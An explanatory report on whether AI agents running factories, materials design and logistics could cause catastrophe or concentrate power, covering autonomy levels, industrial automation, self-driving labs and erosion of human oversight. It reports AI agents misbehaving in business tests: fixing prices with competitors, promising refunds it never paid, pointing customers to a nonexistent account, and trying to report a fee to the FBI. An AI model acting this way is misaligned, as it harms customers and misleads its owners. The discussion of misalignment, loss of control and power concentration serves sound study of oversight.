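# Would AI that runs factories, materials design and national logistics risk catastrophe or concentrate power?

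## The three kinds of automation and the dispute about them

Industrial automation is the use of machines and software to make and move goods with little or no human involvement. For most of its history, each machine took over one task, such as grinding grain, weaving cloth or holding a furnace at a set temperature. AI developers now sell systems that work across many kinds of task, and their customers are starting to use them to run factories, design materials and plan the movement of goods, three functions on which every economy depends. Some researchers argue that handing these functions to highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe, or leave a very small group of people with power over everyone else. Others see this as the latest stage of a process that industrial societies have managed for two centuries.

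### Factories, materials and freight

Running a factory means continually making decisions, such as how many water pumps of each model to build this week, how fast to run the line, when to stop a machine for repair and which castings to scrap. Machines already do most of the physical work in mass production, and few of them look like robots. In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future manufacturing, explains that factories rely on long chains of simple devices that each perform a single motion. If such a device costs a hundredth as much as a general-purpose robot and works ten times as fast, a factory gets 1,000 times the output for the same money. Drexler therefore expects AI to change manufacturing mainly by designing these specialised machines, which is slow and expensive work for human engineers.

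Designing a material means finding a substance that does a particular job. The pump maker might need a rubber seal that survives hot salt water without a costly additive. Chemists propose recipes, mix samples, test them until they fail and adjust the recipes. The seal they choose determines where the pump can work and which raw materials the company must buy.

Moving goods across a country is mostly an allocation problem. Flour travels by rail from mills to regional warehouses and then by lorry to shops. When snow closes a line, a planner decides which trains take a longer route and which towns wait for deliveries.

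Factories, materials design and logistics together determine what a society can make, what it makes things from, and who receives them. They also depend on each other. A better seal is useless until a factory can mould it and a lorry can deliver it. Whoever directs all three has a say over nearly every physical thing that other people need, including weapons. Drexler expects AI to speed up the design and production of weapons along with everything else.

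### A plant that runs short of a part

Engineers were grading automation long before today's AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the history from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment to the levels that the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles. Three levels are enough to follow the dispute about industry. Suppose a fire closes the factory that supplies the pump plant's bearings, and the plant has enough in stock for four days.

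A system that advises would forecast the day the bearings will run out and list some remedies, such as buying from another supplier at a higher price or switching the line to a model that uses a different bearing. A production planner reads the list and decides what to do. If the forecast is wrong, the planner has a chance to notice before anyone acts on it.

A narrow control system is software that performs one bounded task by itself within fixed limits. The plant's reordering software might place an order whenever stock falls below 2,000 bearings, up to a set price, with any supplier on the purchasing manager's list. If no supplier on the list can deliver, the software can only raise an alarm. These limits make it inflexible but also easy to predict.

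A general AI agent can use tools to plan and carry out many kinds of task with little step-by-step instruction. If told to keep pumps shipping, it could ask thirty suppliers for quotes, find that none has the right bearing, redesign the pump housing to fit a more common one, test the design in simulation, reprogram the machine tools that cut the housing, and book the freight. If the new bearing corrodes, it could look for a different alloy. Pumps would still be scarce for a week or two, so the agent would also decide whether to fill orders first for a hospital, a mine or whichever customer pays most. In responding to a shortage of one part, the agent could therefore take on factory operation, materials design and logistics without anyone specifying the steps in advance.

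How much an agent can do is a separate matter from how much its owners let it do. Delegation means giving a system the authority to make and carry out a decision without prior human approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy deliberately, whatever its capability, and they grade autonomy by the role that remains for the user. Their scale has five roles, and the pump plant's planner could hold any of them with the same agent:

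- As an operator, the planner does the planning and calls on the agent for a quotation or a drawing.
- As a collaborator, the planner divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
- As a consultant, the planner answers questions and gives preferences while the agent leads.
- As an approver, the planner sees only the risky steps, such as the new housing design.
- As an observer, the planner watches.

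A manager could give an advisory AI effective control of production in an afternoon by changing its permissions, without any advance in AI.

Narrow systems also hold delegated authority. A furnace controller adjusts the burners without a person approving each change, and nobody worries much about it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) helps explain why. It describes AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how strongly a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. A furnace controller has plenty of autonomy and a real effect on the furnace, but it has one simple goal and no generality. The worry about industry concerns systems that rank high on all four dimensions.

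Even modest automation changes the jobs around it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Once an agent handles shortages, the pump plant's planner supervises the agent, which requires a different skill.

### Oversight, misalignment, catastrophe and power

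Oversight is people's practical ability to understand, correct and stop what a system does. It has to be practical because a stop button is of little use to a planner who cannot tell when to press it, or whose plant cannot run afterwards. Oversight includes more than having a "human in the loop", where people review and approve each action before the system carries it out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that approving every action is an extreme form of oversight, which tends to make reviewers approve actions without really checking them. They prefer audits, monitoring, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold.

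*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. On that definition, a country that oversees every AI system tolerably well can still lose control of its food supply through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control of anything.

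A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong aim, but one that fitted its training. The industrial equivalent might be an agent meant to keep a country's pump factories supplied with bearings that has learned to keep one warehouse full, and hoards bearings while other factories stand idle. If a broken sensor causes the same hoarding, that is a malfunction. If the owner told the agent to hoard, the agent is doing what its owner intended, however bad that is for everybody else.

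Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, or a lasting loss of humanity's ability to govern itself. A month without new pumps or an ordinary recession would fall far short of that.

Power becomes concentrated when a few people or organisations can decide matters that many could previously influence or block. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power "extreme" only if AI enables a small group to acquire the power, the group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A manufacturer that doubles its market share gains some power but meets none of these conditions.

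### Why the two risks are distinct

Perfectly obedient systems could concentrate power. If one company's agents ran most of a country's mills, plants and freight, and did exactly what its directors asked, the directors could decide which towns get flour. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a forecast, assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Under those assumptions, it estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Most of that probability involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so they are weak evidence about how likely the outcome is, but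 they do show that someone can assume there is no misalignment and still find much to worry about.

A catastrophe could also happen without anyone gaining power. If thousands of plants had separate owners, none large enough to dictate to others, but all licensed the same scheduling model, one faulty update could stop the flour mills, the pump plants and the railways on the same morning. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once because they share a component, supplier or model. If the stoppage lasted for months, people would die from lack of food, medicine and clean water.

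Measures against one risk can make the other worse. Putting all automated industry under a single careful operator might prevent accidents, but it would give that operator the kind of power others should fear. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the possibility that concentration could reduce other risks from AI as an argument against working on the problem.

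In the extreme case, concentration of power is a catastrophe by the definition above, because a tiny group that ruled everyone permanently would end humanity's ability to govern itself. A company's size can also turn an accident into a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor are generally not very worried about accidents, but they make an exception for a company so big that it could ruin civilisation before its own carelessness put it out of business. They give the example of a misbehaving agent that controls almost every consumer device, and they consider the concentration of power in that case a bigger problem than the accident.

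### The two positions

One side holds that delegating widely to generally capable AI would be unlike any earlier automation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that past technology either made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, which left people free to move to more complex work. AI may compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, including that more complex work. Firms that insist on strict human oversight of investment, supply chains and resource allocation would then lose business to firms that delegate. The paper warns that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any machine rebelling. Others on this side worry more that a misaligned system will seize control, or that people will use obedient systems to seize it.

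The other side holds that this is ordinary automation, however impressive. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to spread through the economy over decades and think that people and organisations will stay in charge of it, with supervising machines becoming a growing share of human work. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that harm arises when someone deploys a system, so companies, regulators and the public have many chances to intervene between an invention and its effects. The long life of industrial equipment gives some support to the slow pace they expect. *The industrial world is running AI on the wrong clock* (Moffat and Allgood, 2026) puts the working life of a power plant at 40 years and a grid at 50. However, Moffat runs an industrial software company, and he and Allgood want to get AI into such equipment from the start.

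Narayanan and Kapoor agree with their opponents that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they think people can prevent that capability from leading to power by limiting what systems may do. They also disagree with Kulveit and colleagues, who expect competition to hurt firms that keep strict oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth buying.

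Someone can take one side of the dispute on the economy and the other on safety. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view that AI will change employment slowly but worries much more than they do about its dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their argument about slow adoption offers no reassurance about deliberate misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first. Their case on misuse relies on defenders being able to keep up.

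Most of the quarrel comes down to questions of cause and effect:

1. How much authority over production have companies and governments already delegated to AI, and at which of the three levels?
2. Does delegation wear away people's ability to understand, correct and stop automated production, even when nobody intends it to?
3. Could a single fault stop enough plants and supply lines, for long enough, to kill people on a mass scale?
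4. What could a misaligned system do with control of factories and freight that it could not do with computers alone?
5. How fast can automated industry spread, and could factories that build factories make it grow much faster than industry ever has?
6. Does AI make it efficient to direct production from one centre, when earlier attempts at central planning ran short of information?
7. If those in power no longer need workers to make and move things, what else would restrain them?

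## What AI decides today in factories, laboratories and supply chains

Software already makes nearly all the decisions in a modern plant, by number. A controller that adjusts a valve ten times a second makes 864,000 adjustments a day, and a large chemical works has thousands of controllers. But each adjustment is tiny, and an engineer decided beforehand how far the valve may move. The dispute depends on how many decisions with large consequences software makes before anyone approves them. That number is far smaller, and it differs a good deal between factories, laboratories and supply chains.

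### From the valve to the order book

Engineers arrange factory control in layers, which the international standard ISA-95 numbers from 0 to 4. Level 0 is the physical process, such as cutting metal or burning gas in a furnace. Level 1 is the sensors and machine controllers, level 2 is the control room, level 3 is production scheduling, and level 4 is company planning. Each level sets targets for the one below it and operates over a longer timescale, from milliseconds at the bottom to months at the top.

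A furnace controller compares the measured temperature with its target and treats the difference as an error, *e*. Most industrial controllers then work out the burner setting, *u*, from one formula:

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d (d*e*/d*t*)

The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer picks the three constants.

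The control room sets the targets. In refineries and chemical plants, it often does this with model predictive control, software that simulates the next hour or so, finds the best sequence of settings within fixed limits, applies the first one, and repeats the process a minute later. Operators can switch it off and control the plant by hand. By design, separate safety systems can overrule both the operators and the software and shut the plant down.

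Scheduling is the first level at which people see decisions before they take effect. At the pump plant, the software might assign 600 jobs to 20 machines to minimize late orders, given that each machine can do only one job at a time and a casting has to arrive before anyone can cut it. The planner reviews the schedule and changes it, perhaps because a lathe has been making an odd noise. One level up, planning software forecasts sales, works out which parts the plant will need and drafts the purchase orders. Managers still choose the products, prices, main suppliers and new buildings.

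AI has been entering this structure at both the top and the bottom. At the bottom, it is taking over control tasks that the standard formula handles badly. The Japanese control company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR announced in 2022 that a learned controller had run a distillation column for 35 days without human intervention. Operators had previously worked the valves by hand because ordinary controllers could not handle changes in the weather and in the supply of waste heat. The plant then adopted the system permanently, which gave AI real authority that people had held, but only over some valves.

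*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI that at first only recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators found that acting on the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the AI apply them itself. This is probably a common reason for letting AI act without approval. Every five minutes, the AI reads thousands of sensors and chooses the settings that should use the least energy. The local control system checks each choice against its own limits before acting, and operators can take back control at any time.

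General-purpose AI mostly enters factories through office software. Siemens sells an assistant that drafts code for machine controllers from an engineer's description, and the engineer tests the code before loading it. The assistant has no authority over the machine, but it helps write the rules the machine will follow. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* describes a wider merging of company data systems with the systems that control equipment. As these systems merge, an AI agent with access to a company's orders will have a more direct route to controlling equipment such as valves.

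### Five million robots and the lights-out plant

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body. They installed 603,000 new ones that year. China installed 354,000 of these, or 59%, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026), while installations in the European Union fell by 11%. China had about 2 million industrial robots in 2024, the latest year covered in the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

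Chinese suppliers sold 55% of the robots installed in China, or 195,000 units. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics makers bought the most, at 96,400 units, and that installations grew by 38% in the car industry and 44% in metal and machinery. But installations fell by 37% in Chinese food and drink plants and by 92% in textiles, according to Popa.

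These figures measure automated movement and provide little information about decisions. The federation counts any "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that moves in three or more axes, so an arm that repeats the same weld for years counts the same as one that learns from its mistakes. Factory workers also far outnumber robots. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. South Korea has the highest ratio, with 1,066 per 10,000, or about one for every nine.

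Newer, more general robots have also done narrow jobs so far. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into welding fixtures. BMW gave them only this job, although they had learned the skill from data and could in principle learn others.

A lights-out plant can run with nobody inside, and so needs no lighting. The best-known example belongs to FANUC, a Japanese company whose robots build other robots. *Fade to Black* (Null and Caulfield, 2003) reported that the plant made about 50 robots every 24 hours and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. The plant was doing this more than twenty years ago, without AI in the modern sense.

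FANUC removed the labour of making a known product. People still designed the robots and the line, wrote the programs, arranged for parts to arrive, repaired what broke, and decided how many robots the market wanted. Philips's shaver factory in Drachten, the Netherlands, was similar. In *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (2012), the journalist John Markoff reported that it had 128 robot arms and still employed several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as the company's equivalent plant in China. The number of workers in a factory therefore doesn't show who runs it, since people can make every important decision about a nearly empty factory and software could in principle give all the instructions in a crowded one.

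### Prometheus and the design of products

Handing over design matters more, because the design of a pump determines which materials, machines and suppliers it needs. The most heavily funded attempt is Prometheus, a company run by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and former Google executive Vik Bajaj. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) reported in June that the company, then with around 150 employees, had raised $12 billion. The founders say they are building an "artificial general engineer". The company works on the stages before production, such as prototyping, and does not automate factories, although Bezos accepts that its tools could design both robots and factories. GeekWire's *Jeff Bezos describes his $38B startup Prometheus for the first time* quotes him comparing the tools to "a very, very modern version" of computer-aided design.

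Simulation takes up much of the time in engineering. To learn whether a valve will crack, an engineer divides a digital model of it into many small cells, and a computer solves the equations for heat and stress in each. Preparing one such run can take days or weeks. Prometheus trains neural networks to estimate the answer directly, which is much faster and lets the software try far more designs. Training data is hard to find because manufacturers guard their records and some have none. In precision casting, for example, experienced workers still study X-ray images for cracks and adjust the mould by judgement. Prometheus therefore generates much of its data with its own physics simulations.

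Bezos made the boldest claim so far at a conference in California on November 17, 2026. According to *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* (宇航猿, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication GeekPark, he said the Prometheus system can design an analogue chip, a piece of radio equipment or a valve within 12 hours. He said the same job would take a team of 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months, which amounts to at least 60 months of work for one engineer.

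The claim goes well beyond the public evidence. When CNBC asked in June what progress justified the investment, Bezos cited internal benchmarks in which some simulations ran much faster than with traditional methods, and said it was premature to go further (CNBC transcript).

In the transcript, CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj* (2026), he also says that the company is "at the very early stages". By November Bezos' rocket company, Blue Origin, was privately testing the tools on two projects. 宇航猿 also describes a demonstration in which an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter used a single prompt to ask the system to design one. It compared several layouts and chose two rotors turning in opposite directions on one shaft, much like the real aircraft. That is impressive, but the real aircraft's design is public and the model may have learned from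 it. A new valve that held its pressure in an independent test would be better evidence.

The tools have no public release date. One early researcher at the company, speaking anonymously, doubted that a single general engineer could exist, because the branches of engineering differ so much. For now, engineers judge what the system proposes. Bezos has also said that Prometheus may buy parts of companies that could use its technology, and as an owner it could decide how much authority its tools get.

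### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

A self-driving laboratory uses AI and robots to run a series of experiments without a person choosing each one. The software proposes a recipe, robots follow it, instruments measure the result, and the software updates its model before proposing the next one.

The software usually chooses the next recipe by a simple rule. A common one picks the candidate *x* with the highest value of *μ*(*x*) + *κσ*(*x*), where *μ*(*x*) is the model's predicted score, *σ*(*x*) is the uncertainty in that score, and the constant *κ* sets how much weight the uncertainty gets. Suppose the pump maker wants a longer-lasting seal. The model predicts that recipe A will survive 900 hours in hot salt water, give or take 20, and that recipe B will survive 800, give or take 150. With *κ* set to 1, A's total is 920 and B's is 950, so the robots make B. B will probably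 fail sooner than A, but the scientists will learn more from testing it. The scientists choose the goal, the permitted ingredients and the value of *κ*, and the software then chooses which recipes to make.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, is the most famous of these laboratories and the most disputed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and identified the products by X-ray. When a recipe yielded too little of the target, the software tried another. The paper reports that in 17 days the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds, all of them supposedly new.

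*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the products one by one and concluded that none was new. It found the automated reading of the X-ray data unreliable. It also found a flaw in the predictions, which assumed that each element in a crystal keeps to its own positions. In reality, two metals often share positions at random, and chemists already knew many of the resulting mixed compounds. The Berkeley group replied that it had set out to show that a machine could plan and carry out synthesis, and accepted that a person could analyse the samples more carefully. The robots did make things without help, but the laboratory was weakest at judging its own success, which is the step people would most want to be reliable before delegating the others.

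The same problem recurred in 2025, when Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues presented MatterGen in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*. MatterGen is a Microsoft system that proposes crystals with requested properties. The team asked it for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, had one of its proposals made, and measured 169 gigapascals. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound was a disordered one already described in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data.

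Claims about the economic payoff have held up less well. A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents with AI's help. Journalists and economists cited it widely. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the source or validity of the data, or in the research itself, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The figures are therefore not evidence that AI helps or that it doesn't.

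Better results come from teams that made a material and put it to use. *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotic laboratory at MIT that tried more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests in about three months. It found an eight-element catalyst that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium, and the team ran it in a working fuel cell. Researchers could talk to the system in ordinary language, but they still did most of the debugging. In the same year, Microsoft used its AI research tools to find a computer coolant free of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS. The search took about 200 hours, and chemists made a prototype in under four months.

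Before a fuel cell on a bench can become a product, a manufacturer has to find out whether the material lasts, whether anyone can make it by the tonne, and whether regulators will accept it. A self-driving laboratory speeds up the first part of that process but doesn't decide the rest.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest public effort to change this is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The US Department of Energy runs it and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The department plans to connect the government's supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories so that AI agents can propose and test hypotheses. The mission's priorities include critical materials, advanced manufacturing, nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors.

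So far the programme has mostly chosen projects. The first selection came in July 2026, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI of any kind.) *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the October round included $159 million in second-phase awards and $96 million for early-career researchers.

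The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) sums up the year as one of mobilising scientists, securing "billions in public-private partnerships" and laying a foundation for discovery. These are inputs, which is reasonable for a programme whose projects are a few months old, but Genesis can't yet serve as evidence that AI delivers usable materials. The mission's director, Darío Gil, has spent months asking Congress for more money, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). Gil also disputes reports that the department is diverting other research funds to the mission, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

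### Forecasts, stock and routes

Logistics has gone further than factories or laboratories in letting software commit money without human approval. The work involves three calculations, and the result of each is used in the next.

The first is a forecast. Suppose a regional warehouse expects to ship 100 tonnes of flour a day, with a typical error of 20 tonnes, and a new delivery takes four days to arrive. The second calculation sets the stock level that triggers a new order. The warehouse needs 400 tonnes to cover expected demand over those four days, plus a reserve in case demand runs high. If the daily errors are independent, they partly cancel out, so the typical error over four days is 20 × √4, or 40 tonnes. For a 98% chance of not running out before the delivery arrives, the warehouse needs a reserve of about 2.05 times that, or 82 tonnes, so it reorders when stock falls to 482 tonnes.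 If a better forecasting model halved the error, the reserve would shrink to 41 tonnes.

The third calculation is routing. A lorry with ten shops to visit can visit them in 3,628,800 orders, and with twenty shops the number passes two quintillion. Software can't check every order, so it searches for a good one that fits the delivery times and the lorry's capacity. The result also affects the stock calculation, because cheaper trips make it worthwhile to deliver smaller amounts more often. Ideally a company would solve all three problems together, but the joint problem is too big, so most solve them in turn and people step in where the answers conflict.

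*How Amazon Automated Work and Put Its People to Better Use* (2020), by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes an internal Amazon programme called "Hands off the Wheel", under which software took over forecasting, ordering and much of the price-setting from retail managers. Many of those managers moved to other jobs, such as developing products. A manager can still overrule the software on any one product, but nobody can review every forecast. Amazon has said that it forecasts demand for more than 400 million products a day. At one minute per forecast, checking a single day's output would take over 800,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

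AI also directs movement inside the warehouses. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, with robots at more than 300 sites. It also announced an AI model called DeepFleet, which directs the robots' traffic and which Amazon expects to cut their travel time by 10%. Other companies are buying such machines too. According to the International Federation of Robotics, transport and logistics is the leading use of professional service robots, with 117,000 of the almost 250,000 units that suppliers shipped in 2025.

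Armed forces have long used planning software and have mostly kept the final decision for themselves. During the Gulf War of 1991, the US military used the DART program to schedule the transport of up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time. In December 2025 the US Navy announced Ship OS, a $448 million programme that uses software from the data company Palantir to coordinate submarine builders and their suppliers. In a trial at one builder, the time needed to plan a production schedule fell from 160 hours of manual work to under ten minutes. The shipyard's planners still decide whether to follow the schedule, but they have much less reason to draw up their own.

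### Agents in charge of a shop

All the logistics systems above are narrow, even the very large ones. Tests that put a general AI agent in charge of a whole business are recent and small, and most often use a vending machine business.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how well language models could run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500 and had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. The best model ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for a human participant. But every model failed in some runs. In one, the model misread a delivery date, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

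Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an AI agent run a real shop in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people carried the goods. The shop lost money over about a month. Staff talked the agent into discounts. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist, and turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

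The second phase, later that year, went better. Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent proper records of its costs and a procedure to follow before quoting a price, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped little. The agents also nearly agreed a contract for the future delivery of onions before an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such deals. Ordinary business routines did much to make the agent reliable, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

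Better models made more money. In February 2026 Andon Labs, the company behind both tests, ran Claude Opus 4.6 through a newer version of its simulation, and the model turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. It also raised a different worry by fixing prices with competitors and promising refunds that it did not pay. The models on sale in December 2026 are stronger still, so the early blunders are a poor guide to what an agent could do now. The experiments are more useful as a record of what their owners let the models control, which was a few hundred or a few thousand dollars of stock and the right to send emails.

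### Who can overrule the software

The middle column of the table lists decisions that software makes without prior approval. The right-hand column lists the people with formal power to reverse those decisions, though they may lack the time or knowledge to do so.

| Function | Decisions delegated | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and process control | Valve, burner and motor settings within fixed limits | Control-room operators; separate safety systems can stop the plant regardless |
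| Production scheduling | Few; software usually proposes the order of jobs | Production planners and shift supervisors |
| Company planning | Routine orders for parts, up to a set price | Purchasing managers; directors keep products, sites and investment |
| Product design | Which variants to simulate and compare | Engineers, then regulators where the product needs approval |
| Materials research | The next recipe, test and measurement | The laboratory's scientists; manufacturers decide whether to use the material |
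| Retail stock and purchasing | Forecasts, stock levels and most repeat orders | Retail managers, one product at a time |
| Warehouse traffic | Which robot goes where, and when | Site managers, who can halt the robots |
| Military supply and shipbuilding | Few; software proposes schedules | Planners and commanders |
| Small shops run by agents | Stock, prices and dealings with suppliers | The shop's owner |

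## Why people may lose effective oversight of automated production

A control-room operator can take back control of any valve, and a retail manager can change any forecast, but it is much less certain that they would do so at the right moment. Researchers who worry about this describe a gradual process in which software makes more decisions than people can check, the people who check them get out of practice, and the reasons for each decision become harder to assess. Companies that check less then undercut companies that check more. This could happen without anyone deliberately giving up control or the software deliberately misbehaving, although an AI agent that misled its overseers would make every step worse.

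### Ten thousand routes an hour

People may start to lose oversight when an automated system makes more decisions than they can review. Suppose a hypothetical national freight system makes 10,000 routing decisions an hour, and a person needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 20,000 minutes of work every hour, or 334 people working at once. Covering day and night in eight-hour shifts would take about 1,000 reviewers, before allowing for weekends and breaks.

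Now suppose that ten decisions an hour are seriously wrong, for example because they send a hospital's medicine to the wrong city. If the company checks a random 1% of decisions, it needs only four people to review 100 an hour. But they will find only about one serious error every ten hours, while about 99 others go ahead.

Random checks are unlikely to prevent any particular error, but they give the company a fair idea of how often the system makes mistakes. In a week the reviewers would find about 17 errors, and if a faulty update made errors fifty times more common, they would find several within an hour.

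These figures overstate how well reviewers would do, because they assume that a reviewer recognises every serious error. A wrong address is easy to spot, but it is much harder to tell in two minutes whether flour should go to one town before another, since that depends on the other 9,999 decisions. Serious errors are also rare, so approving is almost always the right answer. Someone who reviews 30 decisions an hour would come across a serious error about once every 33 hours, or once in four working days.

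### Bainbridge and the operator who only watches

People are bad at overseeing automated processes, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper covers control rooms in industries such as chemicals, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they think the operator is unreliable. They then leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate, which usually include emergencies.

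Between emergencies, the operator's job is to watch the displays, but when very little happens on them, even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

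Operators who only watch an automated plant also lose the skill they will need in an emergency, because it fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new temperature with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sets the process swinging. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may be a beginner again. An operator responding to an alarm also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, with no chance to get a feel for the process first. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to do this.

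Bainbridge thought that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. Some operators seem to have resisted automation. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual control.

Automation can also hide a fault until it is serious. If a furnace's burner slowly clogs, the controller opens the fuel valve a little further each day. The temperature on the display stays on target until the valve is fully open, and then it drops. A person running the furnace by hand would probably have noticed weeks earlier that they had to keep opening the valve further.

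Oversight is hardest when the computer is better than the person at the task. A company might install routing software because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than any planner, and then ask a planner to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". The planner can judge whether a decision looks broadly acceptable but can't verify it in the time available, and has no good reason to trust their own view when it differs from the software's.

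Bainbridge suggested several remedies. Operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously, so that people notice. If people have to check a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by a method and at a pace that people can follow, even when that is less efficient. All of these remedies cost money, and they may cost the most for the most successful systems, because their operators get the least practice in ordinary work.

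*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on earlier studies, with no new experiment, but recent evidence from medicine supports its point about practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may account for some of the drop. But the drop is large for so short a period, and these doctors were still doing the whole procedure themselves, which gave them far more practice than an operator gets by only watching.

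### Accepting the machine's answer

People often accept automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. This makes faded skills matter more. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between the resulting errors of commission, such as when a freight reviewer approves a bad route because the system recommended it, and errors of omission, such as when a reviewer overlooks a stranded shipment because the system raised no alarm.

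Even a small amount of extra effort can discourage people from correcting an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. People who already thought well of AI also corrected fewer mistakes.

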